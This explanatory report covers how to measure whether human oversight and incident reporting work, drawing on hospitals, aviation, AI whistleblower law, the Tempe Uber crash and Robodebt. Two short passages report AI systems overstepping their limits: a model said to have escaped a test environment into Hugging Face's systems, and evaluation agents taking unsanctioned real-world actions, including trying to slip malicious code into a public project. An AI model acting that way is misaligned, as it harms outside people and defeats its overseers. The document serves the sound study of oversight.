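Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, made this comparison for adverse events, meaning physical injuries that medical care caused or contributed to. They took 795 records of patients admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004 and looked for injuries in three ways. They checked what staff had voluntarily reported, ran an automated screen of the codes that hospitals assign at discharge, and had trained reviewers search each chart for triggers, such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result. When reviewers found a trigger, they investigated whether an injury had led to it, and a physician made the final decision.

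| Method | Events found at all three hospitals | Events found at Hospital A | Injured patients identified at Hospital A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review with triggers | 354 | 161 | 94.9% |
| Automated screen of discharge codes | 35 | 13 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The last column comes from a fuller review of all of Hospital A's records on the same patients. An executive there who relied on staff reports would have concluded that none of these patients had been harmed. The three methods found 393 events, and staff had reported none of the 22 in the two most severe categories, eight of which were linked to a death.

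Chart review misses events that nobody wrote down, so the true gap may be larger. The hospitals had unusually strong safety programmes and may not be typical. All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the trigger method and partly funded the study, but later work also found a large gap. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reports found about 4% as many events as trigger-based review. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, triggers found drug injuries at 37 times the rate of spontaneous reports.

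The comparison shows how much is missing from the reports, but finding out whether fear is the reason takes other evidence. Classen and colleagues counted injuries whether or not anyone could have prevented them, and a nurse may see no reason to report a known side effect that she treated correctly. Other staff may not have noticed the injury, or may have had no time to fill in the form.

Even an incomplete search can give an estimate of the total. Suppose a company's reviewers report 20 incidents, an outside team searching the system's logs finds 100, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The search found half of the reported incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents:

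total ≈ (reported × found by the search) / found by both = (20 × 100) / 10 = 200

The reviewers therefore reported about one incident in ten. The estimate assumes that reported incidents are no easier to find in the logs than unreported ones. If conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, the true total is higher than 200. This calculation is not possible with the published hospital figures, because the three counts add up to exactly 393 and so show no overlap.

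For an AI system, the triggers could be signs of cleanup, such as a restored backup, a hastily changed password or a reinstated account. People affected by the system's decisions could supply another list of incidents. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 Dutch patient records with patients' complaints, legal claims and staff reports. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) notes that published rates of adverse events vary widely, so whoever runs the search should keep the method constant. Otherwise, a change of tool or reviewers could look like a change in safety.

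### Measuring fear

Safety-culture surveys include direct questions about fear. In the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, a standard American questionnaire, staff say whether they feel that colleagues or managers hold mistakes against them, and whether an incident report seems to target the person instead of the problem. *Exploring Safety Culture in the ICU of a Large Acute Teaching Hospital* set out to combine this survey with chart review and staff reports in one intensive care unit. These sources are more useful together than alone. If many events go unreported and staff say that mistakes count against them, fear is a plausible cause. If staff say the opposite, a manager might first check whether the form takes too long or whether staff recognise the events at all.

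Staff may hide fear in these surveys, just as they may hide distress, and averages can hide the fear of a small group. If ten permanent employees feel safe and two agency workers do not, the average score will be reassuring, even though the agency workers may see the most.

Another way to measure fear of retaliation is to compare anonymous and named reporting. A company could let a randomly chosen half of its teams report anonymously and require names from the rest. More reports from the anonymous teams would suggest that fear of being identified was holding people back. But a form without names is also quicker to fill in and may attract weak complaints that nobody would sign, so someone must judge what the reports contain. Anonymity also does little to protect a reviewer when only one other person saw the fault.

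Comparing report counts from anonymous and named channels cannot measure fear of retaliation when the channels have different users. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two tools run by the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act. The complaints tool is open to the public and requires complainants to identify themselves. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to an AI provider, who can stay anonymous. A higher count from the whistleblower tool would therefore be weak evidence of fear.

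A long delay between noticing a problem and reporting it may mean that the reviewer was weighing the risk of retaliation. Analysts can often use system logs to find when a reviewer first opened the faulty item. But they can only measure the delay for people who eventually report. If nine reviewers in ten never report and the tenth does so after an hour, the average measured delay is an hour. Analysts should include the other nine as not having reported yet, and give the share of known problems that somebody had reported within a day, a week and a month.

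The most direct measure of retaliation is what later happens to people who report. An employer, or preferably an outside body, could compare their dismissals, pay and contract renewals with those of similar colleagues who did not report. The numbers will usually be small. If 10% of staff leave in an ordinary year, there is about a one in four chance that at least two of any ten people will leave, so two departures among ten reporters prove little. People who report may also have been in conflict with a manager before they reported. And a company can stop sending work to a freelance labeller without recording a dismissal.

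### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

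Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of what went wrong, including their own mistakes. Analysts may call the reporter for details before they remove the identifying information and return a slip that proves the person filed a report. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided they reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and they have no other recent violation on record. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. It also binds only the FAA, so an employer who learned of the mistake by other means could still punish the reporter.

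People have filed well over a million reports, and NASA has used them to issue alerts about confusing charts, runway markings and equipment. This is good evidence that limited immunity encourages people to report information the regulator would otherwise lack. It does not show what share of events people report. Measuring that share would require an independent search for events, like the one in the hospitals.

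Report counts from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot be used as accident rates, because the system mainly collects near misses and hazards, and the immunity for people who file reports does not cover accidents. Several people may report the same event, while nobody reports another. People also have the most reason to file when they expect the FAA to find out, so reports of a particular mistake can rise when the FAA gets better at detecting it, even if pilots make it less often. A campaign that encourages reporting has the same effect. NASA warns users of the database not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports.

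The most useful feature of NASA's reporting system for AI oversight is its protection for people who report their own errors. A reviewer who realises an hour later that she approved a dangerous command has useful information about the control, but whistleblower laws would do little to protect her because they mainly cover people who expose somebody else's wrongdoing. A company could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report honest mistakes. But the company is also the employer, so an outside body would have to receive the reports for this to resemble NASA's system.

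### Contracts and dismissals in AI work

Employees of AI companies have described pressure to keep quiet both before and after they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat can keep employees quiet without being carried out, and a count of punished employees would have missed this one. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

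The facts of a more recent case are disputed. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing fits retaliation, but also an unrelated complaint that happened to arrive in the same weeks. To decide between them, an investigator would want to know when the company began looking into the discrimination claim and how it had treated other people accused of similar conduct. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger laws, concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

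Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, has sued the company, alleging that it fired him illegally, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Kim says he repeatedly warned executives that releasing the chatbot Grok without proper guardrails "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. He was due to present his safety findings to the team in mid-September 2025, and he alleges that a co-founder fired him before he could do so. When the article appeared, neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented, and no court had yet tested the claims.

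Content moderators have brought similar claims with much less money behind them. In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a Facebook moderator in Nairobi, after he had helped organise colleagues to demand better pay and conditions. He sued Sama and Meta in 2022, alleging among other things that they had suppressed an attempt to form a union. Sama, which had accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, denied wrongdoing. The larger group of moderators whose psychiatric reports are before the Kenyan courts lost their jobs in 2023, when Sama gave up moderation, saying it wanted to concentrate on other work. These moderators allege that the redundancies were unlawful and that Meta's next contractor refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. The ruling allowed both cases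 to go ahead but did not decide whether anybody had retaliated.

The people who rate AI answers often work for contractors rather than for the company whose product they judge. In September 2025 the contractor GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who had worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, alleging that they had lost their jobs for speaking up. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers and responsible for working conditions. A rater in this position may have nobody to complain to except a contractor that depends on pleasing its client.

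These cases show how retaliation could happen and what harm it might do but, like the Kenyan diagnoses, they cannot show how common it is. They leave out people who kept quiet or settled on confidential terms, and any whose employers listened to them.

### Who the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, forbids the largest AI developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or from making contracts that prevent such a report (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the problem. The law does not protect reports to the press, so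 it would not have covered the kind of public warning that Kokotajlo wanted to be free to give.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule addresses the problem in the disputed OpenAI case, where outsiders know the timing but not the motive.

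A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it involves one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York protects warnings about serious harm to one person. All employees in California can still report a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

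LawAI also points out that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause, a stricter test. If she reports a hunch and her name leaks, she may have used the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the law. Developers often rely on contractors and outside evaluators for red-teaming and safety tests, but the protections don't cover them. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost it more.

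Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. A low number in the first summary could mean that employees had little to report or that they were afraid to report it, as with Hospital A's zero.

The European Union protects more kinds of worker. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to its Whistleblowing Directive that the directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. The employer must show that any harmful treatment was unrelated to the report. Organisations with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, but workers can go straight to the authorities. They can go public only under certain conditions, such as when nobody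 acts within the time allowed or the danger is imminent.

The protection depends on national laws, and in 2024 the European Commission found weaknesses in how several countries had written them. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether a worker can report risks from a model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap for oversight because a developer's own staff may be the only people who see such a model misbehave.

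The AI Office's anonymous tool covers more people than the legal protection does. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone professionally connected to a provider within the office's remit, and lets them answer follow-up questions without giving a name. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. A labeller in Nairobi who works on a European company's model could apparently use the tool. But the directive protects her from retaliation only if EU law governs her working relationship, so if her employer guesses who wrote the report, she probably has to rely on Kenyan law.

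The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector workers who warn about AI. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, and that private-sector protections apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether federal law would have protected her, because the danger might not have been illegal.

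The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, after an attempt to fast-track it in September. The article says the bill covers independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

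Congress could also displace California's rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bring state laws on frontier AI safety under federal control, according to the office of one of its drafters. Workers in California therefore cannot be sure their current protections will last.

Together, these laws best protect a safety specialist on the staff of a large developer. They do much less for a contract red-teamer in California, and least for a labeller employed by an outsourcing company abroad. The labeller may have read more of the model's worst output than anyone else, and may already be suffering psychological effects from it.

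### Catches that go no further

A developer who refuses a command at a permission prompt stops it herself. Many reviewers have no such power and can prevent harm only by telling somebody who does. Suppose they notice 90% of a system's harmful decisions, report 40% of those they notice, and managers act in time on 80% of the reports. The organisation then stops 29% of the harmful decisions:

0.90 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.29

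Training that raised the catch rate to 99% would raise the share of errors that reviewers both catch and report to only 32%. Making reporting safe enough that reviewers report twice as many of the errors they catch would raise that share to 58%. A test that plants errors and records only whether reviewers notice them would give this control a score of 90% both before and after reporting improved.

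Whether managers act on reports matters as much as the other factors, because they can ignore a report even when the person who made it is protected from punishment. Staff warned about Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, but it continued for years. A reviewer who has seen a warning ignored may decide that making another isn't worth the risk, so managers who ignore reports will probably receive fewer of them.

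## Investigations of accidents and failed programmes

When managers ignore warnings, the evidence usually stays in emails, video archives and people's memories until something goes badly wrong and investigators collect it. A formal investigation can trace a sequence that surveys and logs miss, from how an organisation set up a job, to what the worker did, to the harm that followed. Investigators can often obtain phone records, internal messages and footage that few employers would give researchers.

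Such a case shows that a sequence of events can happen, but not how often. Investigators start from the harm, so they rarely examine organisations that ran the same control under the same conditions and had no accident. They also know the outcome, which makes some warnings look clearer than they did at the time. A manager who ignored one correct warning may have received fifty false ones, and the investigators may never hear of those.

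### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

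The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the collision using the car's data and footage from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
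|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
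| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer away |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people who did.

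Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but did not alert her. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. In signal detection terms, Uber set a strict criterion for automatic braking and relied on the operator to respond when the software did not brake. The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, so she had to notice the danger without help.

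The car also had Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre that repeated the scenario with a dummy on a test track also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

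An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB estimates that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

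### The second operator and the unwatched footage

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and the other recorded events on a laptop. That autumn, after a new tablet had made the recording simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

Uber told CityLab (2018) that the second person had only taken notes and was never responsible for safety. That may have matched the job description, but a former operator, Ryan Kelley, said that his colleagues also watched the pavements for people about to step into the road. Their presence helped the person at the wheel stay alert. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. An employer that looks only at job descriptions before cutting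 a post can easily miss this informal help.

Kelley and another former operator described shifts of eight to ten hours on the same few routes with a single scheduled half-hour break. One said that as the software improved, he could go an hour or two without needing to take the wheel. Uber replied that operators could rest as often as they needed. Both men spoke after the crash, and Uber had dismissed both for safety violations, which one of them disputed. Their accounts are useful evidence of monotony, but long hours do not explain the Tempe crash. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

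Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It recorded a check only when it found a violation, so the total number of checks is unknown. Because most checks followed a report about a particular person, even a complete record of checks would not have shown how common phone use was.

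Uber also encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of colleagues. But using a phone while driving was officially grounds for dismissal, which gave operators a strong reason not to report it.

Vasquez's employment record showed no sign of a problem. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award in late 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be assessed without checking how often she looked at the road. Investigators found no evidence that a supervisor had reviewed any of her footage before the crash.

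Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, emailed the company's executives a more general warning. He wrote that some operators seemed poorly trained or vetted and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

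Miller's figure is difficult to compare with the company's records, which list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have included minor damage or damage that occurred during manual driving. Five days was also very little time to reorganise a testing programme, although the company could have suspended testing in that time.

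Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022) reports that volunteer test drivers in Google's self-driving project had become distracted or tired nearly a decade earlier, even when told to pay attention.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Although the agency says it does not assign blame, a reader who sees the operator's failure named as the cause and Uber's failures listed as contributing factors may well conclude that the operator was mainly at fault.

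Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB should not have named Vasquez as the cause, because its own analysis makes a loss of vigilance look inevitable after so many uneventful trips. "Inevitable" is too strong, because the investigation did not establish how other operators behaved on the same route, which Uber's cars had travelled about 50,000 times. If most operators, like Vasquez, spent a third of the trip looking down, the job was the main problem, but if hardly any did, her conduct was exceptional. Reviewing a random sample of the archived footage could have helped to settle this.

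The NTSB's recommendations had a different focus from its statement of cause. It addressed them to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle agencies, because these organisations could make another crash less likely. By then, Uber had brought back the second operator, installed cameras that sound a chime when someone looks away for several seconds, and limited time at the wheel to four hours per shift. It had also stopped delaying emergency braking and lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. These changes are sensible, but Uber made them together, so nobody could tell from later safety records which of them worked.

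NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez received three years of supervised probation in the criminal case, while prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show and said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

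*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. Operators relied on a misleading indicator, thought there was too much water, and shut off the pumps that could have helped. Early headlines blamed human error. By contrast, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the machine's technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that the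 accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The Tempe crash fits the idea less well than Three Mile Island does. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and a rule against using her phone. But she could not control Uber's decision to make her attention almost the only safeguard, and experiments on vigilance suggest that attention is likely to fade in a job like hers. It seems fair to hold her responsible for looking away, but not for the lack of a safeguard that would have worked when she did.

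Elish chose a few famous accidents and looked at how the press and officials described them, so the work cannot show how often operators take too much of the blame. But the idea is useful to investigators. Before accepting "human error" as an explanation, an investigator should find out what the operator could see, what they could change, and who decided they would have to do the job alone.

### Robodebt

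Unlike in Tempe, where one overworked operator remained as a safeguard, the government removed most of the human checks in Australia's Robodebt scheme and sent automated errors straight to the public. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme began in 2015 and used income averaging to compare the incomes that welfare recipients had reported with tax office data.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data often covered a whole year. The scheme spread the annual total evenly across fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim.

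Before Robodebt, officials typically investigated such a mismatch, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the government shifted this work to the person concerned, and the mismatch could become a debt unless they disproved it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not machine learning. It applied the same simple arithmetic to everyone, and any trained official could have understood the flaw. The case is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers respond to an AI model's output. It is better evidence of what can happen when an organisation automates a decision and treats the human check as a cost to be cut.

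The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, published its report in July 2023. The commission considered 1,092 submissions and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Information Age. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) says the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

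The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. These figures do not give a false alarm rate, because in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and some of those people may have owed something under a lawful calculation.

Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, was concerned in 2014, before the robodebt scheme started, that the proposal was going forward without testing. Other public servants said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service.

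The commission also identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that such deaths may have led to internal reviews of the particular cases, but the departments did not review the whole scheme in response. Alan Tudge, one of the ministers responsible, knew of two possibly related deaths and did not order a wider review either.

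A review of one case usually establishes whether staff followed the procedure, but staff can follow a flawed procedure perfectly and still do harm. To find the flaw, someone would have had to recalculate a sample of debts from actual fortnightly pay.

Like the diagnoses in the Kenyan case, the submissions cannot show what share of people suffered distress, but they can show how the harm happened and how officials responded. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns for almost five years. It came from their political opponents, so the commission's own findings carry more weight. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that former prime minister Scott Morrison, earlier one of the ministers responsible, had failed to ask obvious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

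The investigation blamed people higher up rather than the nearest member of staff. It also kept explaining the failure separate from punishing individuals. APSC's *Part A* describes separate inquiries into the conduct of individual public servants, which considered the evidence independently of the commission. This division is sensible because evidence good enough to explain a failure may not be good enough to discipline someone for it.

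The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the agency that pays benefits stop markers on vulnerable people's files from expiring automatically and have staff contact the person before removing one, which would restore a small human check.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Press reports also blame ignored warnings in a more recent case, but there is no official account to check the reports against. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

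Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Maven reportedly ran a model made by Anthropic, Claude, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

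These statements could all be true. Palantir's denial does not rule out over-reliance, because people can trust software too much even when it works as designed. A human decision is weak protection if the person has only a few minutes or sees only an old record. If every source available to the reviewers wrongly listed the school as a military site, even careful reviewers might have approved the strike, and the cause would be wrong information rather than over-reliance on the software.

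The pace of the strikes is alarming, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people may have worked at once and analysts may have prepared targets long before. If 100 people each reviewed ten targets over the 24 hours, they could have spent more than two hours on each. If five people divided the targets among themselves, they had about seven minutes for each. To judge whether over-reliance contributed, investigators would need to establish how many reviewers there were, what they saw, which warnings reached them, and how often they rejected a proposed target. Minab is a reason to investigate these questions, but it does not yet show whether over-reliance contributed.

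### A reviewer who refused

Organisations seldom investigate controls that worked, but the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a useful example. It describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer on the project refused to approve it.

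AISI found no real-world harm and credited human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. But it concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The institute is therefore adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during an evaluation.

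The reviewer had an important advantage over Vasquez because nothing would enter the project until somebody approved it, so delay and doubt both favoured safety. In the car, Vasquez had to act within seconds to prevent harm. Designers can often choose whether a system waits for a person's approval or continues unless the person intervenes, and that choice may matter more than the person's diligence.

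One refusal is not enough to estimate a catch rate, and other reviewers might have approved the same code. AISI has an advantage over investigators who begin with a disaster, because it examined all 122 runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. But it tested the agents under unusually permissive conditions, and very few of their actions reached a person who could approve or refuse them.

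### Warning signs and who had them

| Case | What was visible beforehand | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Phone use on camera, monotonous solo shifts, Miller's email | Operators, supervisors and, in the last five days, executives |
| Robodebt | Objections from staff, complaints, deaths | Front-line staff, departments and ministers |
| Minab | Warnings, according to press reports | Not officially established |
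| UK evaluation | More capable agents with open internet access | The institute, but not the outside reviewer |

In both the Tempe crash and Robodebt, the people closest to the work noticed the problems first, and those with the power to change the controls learned of them piecemeal. Uber treated each phone violation as one operator's misconduct, and Australian officials treated each death as a single case. Neither looked at the cases together to ask whether the operators' job or Robodebt's rules were causing them.

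The UK case differs in that the warning sign was a growing risk rather than a growing burden. AISI admits it accepted open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The reviewer who stopped the code had no part in that decision and no warning that the institute's tests might add to the work of reviewing contributions.

These signs do not reliably predict disaster. Many organisations have bored operators, worried staff and unanswered emails, and most of them never face a public inquiry. But some signs are so easy to check that organisations don't need to wait for proof before checking them. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. If the supervisors had shared the work of watching ten randomly chosen minutes of each operator's driving every month, each would have spent less than three hours a month on it, and an operator who spent a third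 of her time looking down would have been hard to miss.

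## Testing whether a control works in service

Uber could have learned from random checks of footage whether its operators watched the road, but not how many dangers the whole arrangement could stop. That also depends on the software, the alerts, and what happens after someone notices a problem. A company can measure each of these steps well and still misjudge how many dangers they stop together.

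### From separate rates to overall protection

Suppose a company's detector flags 90% of an AI agent's dangerous actions and sends them to reviewers. In a short pilot, fresh reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous actions they see. Based on these rates, the control should stop 72% of the agent's dangerous actions (0.90 × 0.80).

Once the control is in service, a quarter of the work bypasses it. The reviewer now has a full queue and catches 40% of the dangers that reach her. She also has to tell someone else about a danger before anyone acts on it, and she fails to report 10% of the dangers she catches.

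| Step | Share of dangers that get through this step | Share still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The work goes through the control | 75% | 75% |
| The detector flags the danger | 90% | 68% |
| The loaded reviewer catches it | 40% | 27% |
| She reports it | 90% | 24% |

In this invented example, the control stops about 24% of dangers, a third of the rate expected from the pilot. The calculation shows where to spend money. A perfect detector would raise the total only to 27%, ending the bypasses would raise it to 32%, and restoring the reviewer's catch rate to what it was when she was fresh would raise it to 49%.

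The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on every report and that the action works, which doesn't always happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. The sample left out successful runs, including any in which a flag had led to a fix, and an AI model annotated the runs.

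Multiplying the rates is exact if the company measures each one on the dangers that got through the step before. If it measures them separately, it has to assume that a danger's chance of getting through one step is unrelated to its chance at the others. That assumption can easily be false, because people in a hurry may both skip the control and make more dangerous mistakes. If half of all dangers arise in the quarter of work that bypasses the control, the total falls from 24% to 16%.

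Dependence between checks can help when the detector mainly flags obvious dangers, because the reviewer will catch more of those than of dangers in general. It is riskier when two checks are supposed to back each other up. Checks that miss 10% and 20% of dangers would together miss 2% if they were independent, but 10% if the second check misses everything the first one does.

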